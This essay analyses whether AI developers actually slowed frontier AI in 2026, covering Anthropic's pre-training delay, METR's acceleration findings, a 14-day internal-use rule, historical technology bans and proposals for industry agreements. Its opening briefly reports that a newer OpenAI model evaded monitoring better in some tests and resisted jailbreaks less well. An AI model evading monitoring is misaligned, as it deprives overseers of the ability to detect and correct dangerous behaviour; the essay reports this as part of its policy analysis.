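OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 but was selling the next version a month or two later. Despite the extra time, the new version resisted jailbreaks less well and, in some tests, evaded monitoring better. The cancellation is still evidence against the strongest form of the fig-leaf critique, because OpenAI had a finished product and a launch month, and cancelled it because of how the model behaved in a test.

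Two other cases are harder to assess. Business Today reported that Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September with restricted initial access. Companies also launch products in stages to find faults or ration computing power, so staged access alone is weak evidence of restraint. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. In the same remarks, reported by ETV Bharat, he implied that the industry did not need to slow down together. A company that opposes a joint slowdown has a reason to stress its own caution, but it also loses sales by delaying a model.

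The cases that did most to slow development are the hardest to check. Outsiders can see that a company has not released a model, but not whether a training run has stopped or whether the company has moved the same staff and chips to another run.

### Whether Anthropic really postponed anything

Amodei's essay of 30 November contains the fullest account of the latest delay. He wrote that Anthropic had postponed pre-training "by at least six weeks, from November to January", in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The company wanted time to protect the weights and improve the model's alignment, and no incident had forced the decision. Lotz adds that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary.

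Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day training starts. Anthropic also decides alone when its preparations are good enough. That is true, but one piece of evidence predates the essay. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share offering, with the US securities regulator on 26 October. In it, the company said it had delayed pre-training a new frontier model by more than a month, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026).

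Critics cite the prospectus to show that the November announcement was old news, which Anthropic had presented to investors as a risk and to the public as leadership. But the prospectus also makes it more likely that the delay happened, because a false statement in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits. Tech Trenches accepts for that reason that Anthropic moved something. The filing also came five weeks before the essay, so Amodei did not invent the delay to go with his proposals.

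However, the prospectus weakens the claim that Anthropic was putting safety before profit. Both accounts of the prospectus give preventing theft as the reason, and the essay added alignment. Securing a model's weights protects the public, because a thief could remove the model's safeguards, but it also protects the company's most valuable property. A developer that cared only about money might well also have tightened security before training an expensive new model.

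Even a real postponement would not show how much work Anthropic gave up. Archimedes, a commenter on the LessWrong post, suggests that the company may have just finished pre-training other models and could be spending the weeks on post-training as usual. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives this some support, reporting that Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models in July, August to September, and September to October. The company therefore had recent models to refine, test and sell at the start of November.

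Another commenter, Jacob Young, thinks an employee would expose a company that used the delay as cover for racing ahead. Employees could reveal that a training run had started early, but they would find it harder to prove that managers would have waited until January anyway, since the managers themselves might not know.

Siegler listed other cynical explanations for the summer's pauses. The leading companies might be trying to keep out competitors, cut spending before their share offerings, or cope with a shortage of computing power. Anthropic is unlikely to be short of money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. A shortage of chips is more plausible, because he expects Anthropic to need more computing power than the roughly $800 billion worth it has already committed to buy. A company short of chips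 loses less by postponing a training run, because it can use the chips to serve customers instead.

The postponement was therefore probably real, but Anthropic may have given up anywhere from almost no progress to more than six weeks' worth. An outside evaluator with access to the company's training schedules could narrow that range. Amodei says that embedded evaluators have begun work at Anthropic. Mowshowitz reports that they are not getting the full employee-like access that the companies promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

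### What restraint cost

On the day the essay was published, Anthropic's shares rose by $14.57, or 15.9%, to $106.45, according to the Associated Press report carried by WPXI. A rise that large suggests investors did not expect the delay to do serious damage, but it doesn't show that they welcomed it. The index company MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced funds that track those indexes to buy. Tech Trenches, despite its suspicion of the essay, concludes that nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to the essay.

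Delay can be expensive for Anthropic. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of the company's revenue in its latest reported quarter came from models less than six months old. Anthropic has also committed to paying at least $417 billion to rent chips and servers, regardless of its sales.

A rough calculation gives an upper estimate of the cost. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion. The calculation assumes that all of that growth came from new models and that every future model arrives six weeks late. If revenue kept growing at that pace, it would be about 16% lower at any given date than without the delays, or about $2.6 billion lower in a quarter the size of the third. The true figure is probably much smaller, because Anthropic postponed one model while it had others ready or nearly ready. It released Fable 5.2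 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, during the delay. Any loss will come months later, when the postponed model would have gone on sale.

Withholding Mythos was probably a larger sacrifice. Anthropic kept a working model from most customers for about four months, in a business where recent models bring in most of the revenue. Amodei writes that Anthropic has given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead at many points. thezvi partly agrees, but thinks Anthropic only sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company in the short term, and that outside circumstances sometimes force its decisions.

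Anthropic told Fortune that it had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April. That was three months before it disclosed its break-ins, so public embarrassment over them can't explain the first transfers. Even at a million dollars each, a year's pay for 150 engineers is less than 1% of the company's third-quarter revenue. Anthropic gave up more in the product work those engineers would otherwise have done.

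RogerDearnaley, another commenter on the LessWrong post, points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. This may matter more than the six-week delay, because it can both slow the company's next models and make them safer. Postponing a training run also frees computing power. Using it for alignment research would benefit the public, while using it to serve customers or refine the next product would offset part of the delay's commercial cost to Anthropic.

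### Twice as fast as the year before

While Amodei was calling for a slower pace, METR researchers examined Anthropic's data on training, computing and unreleased models, and interviewed its staff, from 12 August to 29 October. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to three times.

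The estimate relies largely on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this measure, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the change. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it was very unsure of that number. AI mostly assisted researchers rather than replacing them.

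In informal Slack polls, staff guessed that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, because staff gave them little thought and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. The index has problems too. It covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. But automating more of the research could speed up progress again.

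An estimate based only on public models would have missed much of the change. A safety document for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 gave the acceleration as 1.7 times, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

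METR's finding partly supports critics' charge that Anthropic called for restraint while doing the opposite. It covers the months when Anthropic withheld Mythos and suspended some of its training, and the company still sped up overall. But METR finished its work before the postponed training run was due to begin, so the finding doesn't measure the effect of that delay.

A complete stop of six weeks would not have undone the acceleration. If Anthropic had made no progress for six weeks of a year and advanced 1.9 times as fast as before in the other 46, it would still have advanced about 1.7 times as fast over the whole year. Its actual delay stopped only one part of its work. But a delay now holds back more progress than it used to, because six weeks at the new speed produce about as much as 11 at the old. That strengthens both a company's reason to resist a delay and the public's reason to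 want one.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was trying to remove information that could help other developers go faster. In a reply included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speedup would give rivals "a roadmap".

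McCandlish's argument is reasonable but also convenient for Anthropic, because the same secrecy protects its commercial position. But Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions, including some that embarrassed the company, and say where redactions had affected them. A company that wanted only the appearance of oversight would probably have chosen a reviewer less likely to report that the company was speeding up.

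METR also disagreed with Anthropic about one of the company's own warning signs. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading the later assessment, saying that Anthropic appeared to have passed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR could not have challenged Anthropic's judgement in this way without access to the company's internal data.

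### Fourteen days without the newest model

In the November essay, Amodei also announced a rule aimed at this acceleration. After training any model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Alignment, security and other safety work are exempt. Lotz reports that Amodei presents the rule as an experiment and a small first step towards a limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei wants a law requiring a longer wait.

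Researchers can still use the previous model during the wait, so they lose only the extra speed the new one would have given them. Suppose researchers at Halden, the invented developer, work twice as fast with its newest model as they would without AI, and 1.8 times as fast with the previous one. In 14 days with the previous model, they do work that would take 25.2 days without AI, instead of 28. The new model would let them make up those 2.8 days of work in 1.4 days, which is the delay the rule causes for each new model. If the newest model made them four times as fast and the previous one only twice, the delay would be seven days.

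At today's level of AI assistance, the rule barely slows AI development. It would matter more if a new model suddenly made research much faster, the case Amodei worries about most. Two weeks might also give safety staff time to find dangerous behavior in a model before thousands of copies begin working on its successor.

The rule is also hard to enforce, even for a company that wants to obey it. Research on training methods can make a model both safer and more capable, and Anthropic decides which work counts as safety and which as capability. Tech Trenches notes that the essay suggests an evaluator could judge this, but that it does not say anyone checks the 14 days or publishes a log of which work used the new model. The log would be fairly easy to keep, because the developer runs the model on its own computers.

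### How much restraint a leading company can afford

No company that withheld a model or paused in 2026 lost its place among the leaders. Anthropic withheld Mythos, and in October its best public model was level with OpenAI's on Epoch AI's index. It then raised $81 billion in its share offering. OpenAI paused in August, launched GPT-6 Astra within weeks, paused again and released another version in November. These outcomes contradict the claim that a leading developer can't stop even briefly without falling behind.

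The delays set companies back by less than the usual gap between competitors. At its recent pace, the frontier advances about 1.6 points on that index in six weeks, and the first and third American companies were three points apart in October. A company that stopped improving its models for a year would lose 14 points relative to the frontier. That is more than the frontier's lead over the best open-weight models, so the company would probably end the year selling a worse model than its customers could download. No frontier developer has tested whether it could survive such a pause.

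The companies that paused were also unusually well placed to do so. Anthropic has cash, and it is also protected from impatient investors. Its prospectus describes it as a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its public purpose against shareholders' profits. A company owned by the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial interest in Anthropic can choose a majority of the board, so outside shareholders can't simply vote to end a pause.

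The closest thing to restraint by a weak company came in the summer of 2022, when Anthropic had about 50 employees and had just trained the first Claude. Amodei decided not to release it, partly because he didn't want to start a race. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* recounts that OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later and the race began anyway. The decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, but the company later reached the frontier. The case supports both sides, because holding back did not ruin a small company but did not stop the race either.

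Anthropic was small but had a very advanced model, and it continued its research, so its case doesn't quite test restraint by a developer that is already behind. Such a developer has less to attract customers and staff while it waits, and less influence over what the leaders do. Meta's delay of Muse comes closest, but Meta has income from a huge advertising business. A company that is behind and depends on AI sales might not survive the same delay.

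According to Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own, but thinks that pacing in general must apply to the whole industry. He also reads the company's central business plan as using AI to build better AI, with a warning to investors that Anthropic will lose to rivals if the plan fails. The 14-day rule, announced a month after the prospectus, goes slightly beyond that position on pacing.

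RogerDearnaley defends Anthropic's reluctance to stop alone by arguing that if AI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic gets there first, and a 60% chance when someone else does, stopping makes a good outcome less likely. Like the replacement argument, this assumes that rivals carry on unchanged, and the pauses of 2026 were too brief to test that. No developer tried a year-long pause and had to abandon it because of rivals, so the belief that competition would force a developer to resume still rests on argument and on what the companies say they would do.

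## Technologies that were given up, slowed or not stopped

Governments, companies and scientists have held back other technologies for months or decades. Those cases test the broadest argument that slowing AI is infeasible, which is that somebody will always build a technology once it is possible and powerful enough.

### The technological completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this idea its best-known form. He conjectured that unless scientific and technological development efforts "effectively cease", people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He compared research to pouring sand into a large box. Where the sand lands determines which piles rise first, but the box eventually fills if the pouring continues. A neglected technology gets easier to develop as general knowledge and instruments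 improve, until even a tiny effort succeeds.

The conjecture is a poor argument against a pause because it sets no date, so a capability that arrived 300 years late would still satisfy it. It also concerns capabilities rather than particular machines, so a safer technology that did the same job would count. Bostrom adds that people who obtain a capability may never use it. He also accepts that the conjecture would be false if people could develop some important technology but never did, as would happen under a successful ban.

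In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) go further, arguing that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses. Their company, Mechanize, aims to automate all work, and their essay ends with a job advertisement, so they have an interest in the conclusion. Much of their evidence is simultaneous invention. In 1886, Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones.

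Simultaneous invention is good evidence that unilateral restraint achieves little, but we can learn almost nothing from it about joint restraint. If Bell had lost interest, the world would have had Gray's telephone, but nobody was trying to stop both men. Some inventions also came long after they were possible. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but according to Grace nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although infections were killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year.

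Barnett and his co-authors have a better argument about substitutes. A country can give up nuclear power because coal and gas also heat homes. They think the true test is a technology that offers something irreplaceable, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite international efforts to stop them. They accept human cloning as a counterexample, but point out that it would take decades to give anyone an advantage. So they claim that no society gives up a technology with quick and overwhelming benefits. To test this claim, one has to decide in advance which benefits count as overwhelming. Otherwise, every successful ban will look like proof that the technology's benefits weren't overwhelming. They also concede that delay may be possible, so their argument is mainly that such a technology won't be abandoned.

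In *Technocalvinism*, an essay for the Cosmos Institute, Drago replies that this belief is closer to faith than to law. He wants developers to build AI that keeps people in charge and is good enough to compete with AI that replaces them, an equivalent of renewable energy. He rejects their conclusion but seems to agree that substitutes matter.

For *The Futility of Prohibition*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly looked for every ban on a technology by a nation, culture or religious group in the past 1,000 years and found about 40. He concludes that "prohibitions are in effect postponements", and that they have become shorter as technology has sped up. But his chart of how long bans lasted includes only bans that have ended. If half of all bans lasted ten years and the other half lasted forever, such a chart would show every ban lasting ten years. It also makes recent bans look short, because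 a ban that began 15 years ago can appear only if it lasted less than 15 years.

### Bans that held

In 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Many countries then banned human reproductive cloning. Nobody has credibly reported a cloned baby since, although Chinese researchers announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys. Grace stresses that countries held back from cloning and altering human beings without explicitly coordinating, though she thinks both would make them more competitive. natezsharpe, in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, adds that moral revulsion and the slowness of human development made holding back easier than it would be with AI; if a government had cloned its best scientists in 2000, the clones would only now be finishing their studies.

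Chlorofluorocarbons, which companies used in refrigerators and spray cans, were already a large business when governments acted against them. Chemists warned in 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica. Governments agreed in Montreal in 1987 to cut production, and every member of the United Nations eventually ratified the treaty. The ozone layer is recovering. In 2018 scientists found that somebody was making one of the banned gases again, and they later traced much of it to eastern China, where emissions then fell. The treaty succeeded partly because manufacturers could sell replacement chemicals, and partly because it restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so a country gained little by refusing to join.

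States gave up less when they stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, since they kept the weapons. Fallout from American tests, especially the Castle Bravo explosion of 1954, caused a public outcry, and in 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop such tests. France continued until 1974 and China until 1980, but no state has tested in the atmosphere since. As natezsharpe notes, testing moved underground and the arms race went on. A similar rule for AI would restrict where and how developers test dangerous models, without limiting how capable those models become.

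### Seven months without certain experiments

In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. They feared that an altered bacterium might escape and spread disease. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed on precautions for each level of risk. Most of the work could then resume, but the most dangerous experiments remained off limits.

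The moratorium lasted about seven months and did not ruin the field. Genentech, which used the technique to make human insulin, was founded the year after the meeting. Berg's group had set a definite task for the pause, and the field as a whole decided when that task was finished, whereas Anthropic alone decides when to resume pre-training.

But the biologists had an easier problem than AI developers do. Their field was small and depended heavily on public grants, and almost nobody was selling products made with the technique. A scientist who waited seven months might lose credit for a discovery, but not billions of dollars in revenue. Asilomar is good evidence that competing researchers can stop together for a limited purpose, but we can't infer much from it about whether they would have stopped once Genentech had investors.

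### Broken promises

The United States gave up biological weapons on its own in 1969. In 1972, states signed a convention banning the development and stockpiling of these weapons, and it took effect in 1975. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Moscow did not admit the real cause until 1992.

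The convention had no inspections, and a laboratory that can make vaccines can often make weapons too. The deception shows that a large state can hide a forbidden programme for many years, even after a fatal accident. It didn't lead to a decisive defeat for the United States, because the United States still had nuclear weapons. A state that stopped developing AI while a rival continued in secret might have no comparable protection.

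The second breach came in November 2018, when He Jiankui announced in China the birth of twin girls whose genes he and a small team had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. His work showed that rules and stigma cannot stop everyone when the tools are cheap. But no rush of imitators followed, and his punishment may have strengthened the norm. A prohibition can survive a breach like this because two or three edited children do not endanger everyone else.

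### Rivals who were not racing

In 1939 Albert Einstein and the physicist Leo Szilard warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The United States began the Manhattan Project in 1942. According to Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?*, Germany decided against a comparable effort that year. By late 1944 it was clear to Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, that the Germans had given up, and he asked to leave. Hardly any of his colleagues did the same. The project continued even though the fear of a German bomb that had started it was gone.

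A similar mistake followed the Soviet announcement in August 1957 of a successful test of an intercontinental missile. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a CIA study, dates American fears of falling behind from that year. According to *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), in 1960 the Army and Navy expected 50 Soviet missiles on launchers by mid-1961, the CIA 150 and the Air Force 200. The Air Force expected 700 by mid-1963. In 1961, before a major revision, a document published by the US State Department reported estimates from "a few" to 125. The revised intelligence estimate, reproduced in the US State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), was 10 to 25 launchers.

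The Air Force forecast had therefore been eight to 20 times too high. The Air Force would also have received much of the money for more American missiles, which gave it a reason to believe high numbers. CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) argues that bad estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it, because Soviet advances in missiles and spaceflight had alarmed estimators, politicians and the public. Belfield dates the Soviet decision against a large build-up to 1958, so for several years the United States was racing mainly in response to its own forecasts.

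Neither case shows that fear of a rival is usually mistaken. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) accepts that some sprints for new weapons are justified, but argues for collecting better intelligence before starting one. In 1949 several leading American physicists opposed building a hydrogen bomb. President Truman overruled them in 1950, and the Soviet Union, which had its own programme, tested a bomb partly powered by fusion in 1953. The Soviet Union also raced to develop biological weapons through Biopreparat when the United States had stopped. Governments have both overestimated and underestimated their rivals. In 1939 it was reasonable to risk a wasted project because the alternative might have been a Nazi monopoly on the bomb, but it was much harder to justify continuing without checking again whether Germany was still trying to build one.

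American officials can measure Chinese AI better than their predecessors could count Soviet missiles, because Chinese developers release many models that anyone can test. The officials know much less about Chinese intentions or any secret project.

### Technologies dropped for cost

In the 1960s the American government paid for most of the development of a supersonic airliner. Opponents objected to its sonic booms, its possible damage to the atmosphere and its cost, and Congress ended the funding in March 1971. Consistent with the replacement argument, Britain and France carried on with their rival airliner, Concorde. But the United States lost very little by stopping. Concorde entered service in 1976, only the British and French national airlines bought it, and they retired it in 2003.

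Giving up the airliner is therefore weak evidence that people can resist a powerful technology, because someone who turns down a bad investment might still accept a good one. The same applies to the nuclear-powered bomber, which President Kennedy cancelled in 1961 after nearly 15 years of work and about $1 billion in spending.

The research group AI Impacts tries to exclude such cases. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects only cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harm to others. According to its *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, the group had investigated three by October 2023: nuclear power, vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, and geoengineering, such as spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet.

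Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, estimates that geoengineering could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for a thousandth of the cost, but opposition from scientists and activists has prevented most experiments. In nuclear power, American safety rules raised the cost of building a plant tenfold. Companies then built fewer plants and learned less about making them cheaply, so the rules slowed the technology's development as well as its use. Regulators had a strong reason to be strict, because the public blames them for accidents but rarely gives them credit for benefits.

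Korzekwa mainly questions whether anyone had a strong incentive to pursue the technologies that were given up or slowed. A faster covid vaccine would have been worth a great deal to the world, but Pfizer might not have earned much more from it. Frontier AI is different because its developers already collect much of the value it creates.

These cases also show that restraint can do harm even when it is feasible. Grace reports that from the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year.

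### Counting what nobody built

In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues that people underestimate how often restraint succeeds. Nuclear weapons are well known, but few people know that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned weapons designed to scatter radioactive dust, or that Edward Teller's planned bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. Maas later wrote in a comment that he had collected about 160 candidate cases of delay or restraint, many of which still needed much more analysis.

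Historians can also overcount the viable technologies that people gave up, because many abandoned technologies would never have worked or made money. Maas suggests that Americans turned away from electric cars after 1900 partly because petrol cars seemed more masculine, but the batteries of the time were also poor.

Suppose that 100 dangerous technologies once looked promising, and that people built 60 and dropped 40. If historians remember all the technologies people built but only ten of the ones they dropped, people will seem to have dropped just 14%. If 25 of the 40 were worthless, the true rate of restraint among tempting technologies is 15 out of 75, or 20%. The error from forgetting dropped technologies and the opposite error from counting worthless ones partly cancel in this example. Nobody knows how large these errors really are, so nobody can calculate from history how likely people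 are to hold back AI.

The answer also depends on whether one counts the countries that held back or the technologies that were given up. Maas reports that states began or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The University of Michigan School of Information credits the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 with limiting nuclear weapons to eight or nine countries. Barnett and his colleagues, however, cite nuclear weapons as proof that restraint fails. Most countries held back, often because an ally's weapons protected them, but nuclear weapons still exist. For AI, the number of countries that hold back matters more if each additional developer adds a separate danger. If a single dangerous system anywhere is enough for a catastrophe, it matters more whether the technology is given up everywhere.

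### The cases compared

The ratings of cost, visibility and value below are approximate.

| Technology | Capable actors | Cost of entry | Visibility to outsiders | Commercial and military value | Substitutes | Form of restraint | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reproductive cloning | Many laboratories | Low | Low before a birth | Low for decades | Fertility treatment | National bans and stigma | From 1997 to now |
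| CFCs | Many companies | Moderate | High, through air samples | High commercial | Other chemicals | Treaty with trade limits | From 1987 to now, with breaches |
| Nuclear tests in the atmosphere | Four states in 1963 | Very high | Very high | High military | Underground tests | Treaty | From 1963 for its signatories, 1980 for all |
| Recombinant DNA | Dozens of laboratories | Low | Moderate, through publications | High commercial, but later | Safer experiments | Voluntary moratorium | About seven months |
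| Biological weapons | Dozens of states | Moderate | Very low | Moderate military | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Treaty without inspections | The Soviet Union never complied |
| Gene-edited babies | Many laboratories | Low | Low before an announcement | Low at first | Embryo screening | Laws and professional rules | One known scientist broke it, in 2018 |
| Atomic bomb, 1939–45 | A few states | Very high | Very low | Decisive military | None | Germany's own decision | From 1942 to the end of the war |
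| Intercontinental missiles, 1957–61 | Two states | Very high | Low before spy satellites | High military | Bombers and shorter-range missiles | Soviet decision to build few at first | A few years |
| American supersonic airliner | Three programmes worldwide | Very high | Very high | Low commercial | Ordinary jets | Congress ended funding | From 1971 to now |
| Frontier AI | A few leaders and several followers | Very high to train, low to copy | High for data centres, low for their use | Very high in both | Existing or narrower AI | Pauses by single companies | Weeks to months |

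The substitutes argument fits this table fairly well. Where restraint lasted for decades, the people holding back either had a good alternative or expected little benefit soon. No technology in the table was abandoned everywhere if it offered quick, very large gains and had no substitute. Nine famous cases are too few to establish a general rule, but they make permanently abandoning frontier AI look much harder than banning cloning.

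Whether frontier AI has a substitute depends on who is holding back. If only Anthropic stopped improving its models, customers would leave for better ones, but if every developer stopped, they could all go on selling today's models, which would still be the best available. natezsharpe favours a related proposal, under which developers would build AI that is highly autonomous, general or intelligent, perhaps two of these at once, but never all three. AlphaFold, for example, is very capable at one task, predicting the structure of proteins, and poses no threat of taking over. Barnett and colleagues object that a tool that needs a human operator will lose to a system that doesn't, as a person vacuuming one room would lose to a thousand robots cleaning a thousand rooms. They are probably right about an open market, so such a limit would have to bind every developer.

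### Where frontier AI is harder to hold back

Each new frontier AI model brings in revenue that helps pay for the next. Maas finds that states and companies have more easily dropped technologies that took a long time to develop, had uncertain results and offered nothing to sell along the way. The nuclear-powered bomber, for example, could earn nothing until it could fly.

A second difficulty is that AI models are easy to copy. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that governments find it much easier to prevent an invention than its spread. A country that copies an existing nuclear design still needs uranium and factories, whereas anyone can copy a model's weights in hours and run them on far fewer chips than it took to train them. Restraint would therefore have to come before training, and delaying a release would not be enough.

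A single breach could also matter more with AI. Korzekwa points out that people who worry about nuclear waste think two power plants are about twice as bad as one. The Montreal Protocol could work despite a few illegal factories because the harm they did was also roughly proportional to their number. If one sufficiently powerful AI system could endanger everyone, rules as effective as those on nuclear power would still fail.

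Scientific disapproval held back geoengineering research while the field was tiny, but that restraint was fragile. After the prominent atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen published a paper on geoengineering in 2006, the number of papers rose more than 20-fold within two years. Disapproval may do less to slow AI, because many thousands of researchers have built careers on it. Limits on use may also slow AI less than they slowed nuclear power, because a developer can keep improving models it uses only internally.

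### Where it may be easier

Far fewer organisations can train a frontier model than could make CFCs or edit an embryo. AI Impacts also notes that only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work at several stages of the chip supply chain, so a government that wanted to limit training would have few companies to monitor. A data centre large enough for frontier training is much harder to hide than Biopreparat's laboratories were. But Korzekwa warns that outsiders may find it hard to tell whether the chips inside are training a model or updating a search engine.

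Innovation also tends to stay in a few cities with the right people, money and institutions. According to AI Impacts, when regulation crushes an industry in one of these places, the industry doesn't usually just move abroad. American regulation of nuclear power seems to have slowed reactor research worldwide, and countries building plants today still use pre-1970 designs. This is encouraging for restraint led by the United States, but less so because China already has strong AI developers.

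Most of the global pauses that AI Impacts examines have lasted about 50 years. Barnett argues that an indefinite pause on AI would eventually require a worldwide police state, because better methods would let people train dangerous models on ordinary computers. AI Impacts replies that a police state would not last either unless each generation persuaded the next to keep it, and that methods would improve more slowly once money and talent had left the field.

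Suppose a dangerous training run needs 100,000 chips today, and better methods halve that number every year. After ten years the run needs about 100 chips, which a small company could buy. If a ban slows progress so that each halving takes three years, reaching that point takes 30 years. At this slower rate, one chip would be enough after 50 years, so a ban on large data centres alone could not remain effective that long unless progress slowed further.

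## How an agreement between developers could be kept

Anthropic's June 2026 post *When AI builds itself* included the idea of a worldwide mechanism for slowing or pausing AI. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Anthropic wrote that several well-funded developers at or near the frontier, in several countries, would have to agree to a slowdown. They would also need a credible way to show that they had slowed. Scientific American reports that Anthropic loosely modeled the idea on the agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles.

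In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each side could count the other's missiles, watch their destruction and keep inspectors at the gate of one missile plant. Either could leave if the other cheated, and the United States left in 2019, accusing Russia of a breach. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, had built many such missiles. An agreement on AI would need to set a measurable limit, provide a way to detect breaches, attach a consequence to them, and include every developer that matters.

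### What the rule would limit

Amodei's September plan had three steps. Evaluators would work inside each developer, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In November he turned the domestic part into five principles for an American law, which NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026) and InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describe:

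1. Developers assess the risks of models they train and use internally, as well as those they sell, and report serious incidents publicly.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control.
3. Evaluators with access like an employee's work inside each developer.
4. After training an advanced model, a developer waits 60 to 90 days before using it to make later models more capable.
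5. The authorities can block the training or use of a model if its capabilities pass certain thresholds without matching progress in safeguards.

The wait is the only one of these rules that specifies a number. Amodei compares it to the control rod that keeps a nuclear reaction from running away, and he would let regulators extend the wait, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026). In the earlier example of Halden's researchers, a 90-day wait delays the next model by nine days, or by 45 if the new model doubles their speed. The wait starts when training ends, so unless the law also covers unfinished versions, a developer could use one to help develop the next model while training continues.

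The fifth principle could slow development much more, but it needs a measure of capability, and Amodei has not named one. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers pacing to a pause.

### A limit based on predicting text

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree not to cross certain capability thresholds until they can understand and monitor their models better. They would set those thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. To calculate it, a developer takes text the model has never seen and records the probability the model gave to each actual next token (a word or part of a word). The log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, and a lower value means the model predicts the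 text better.

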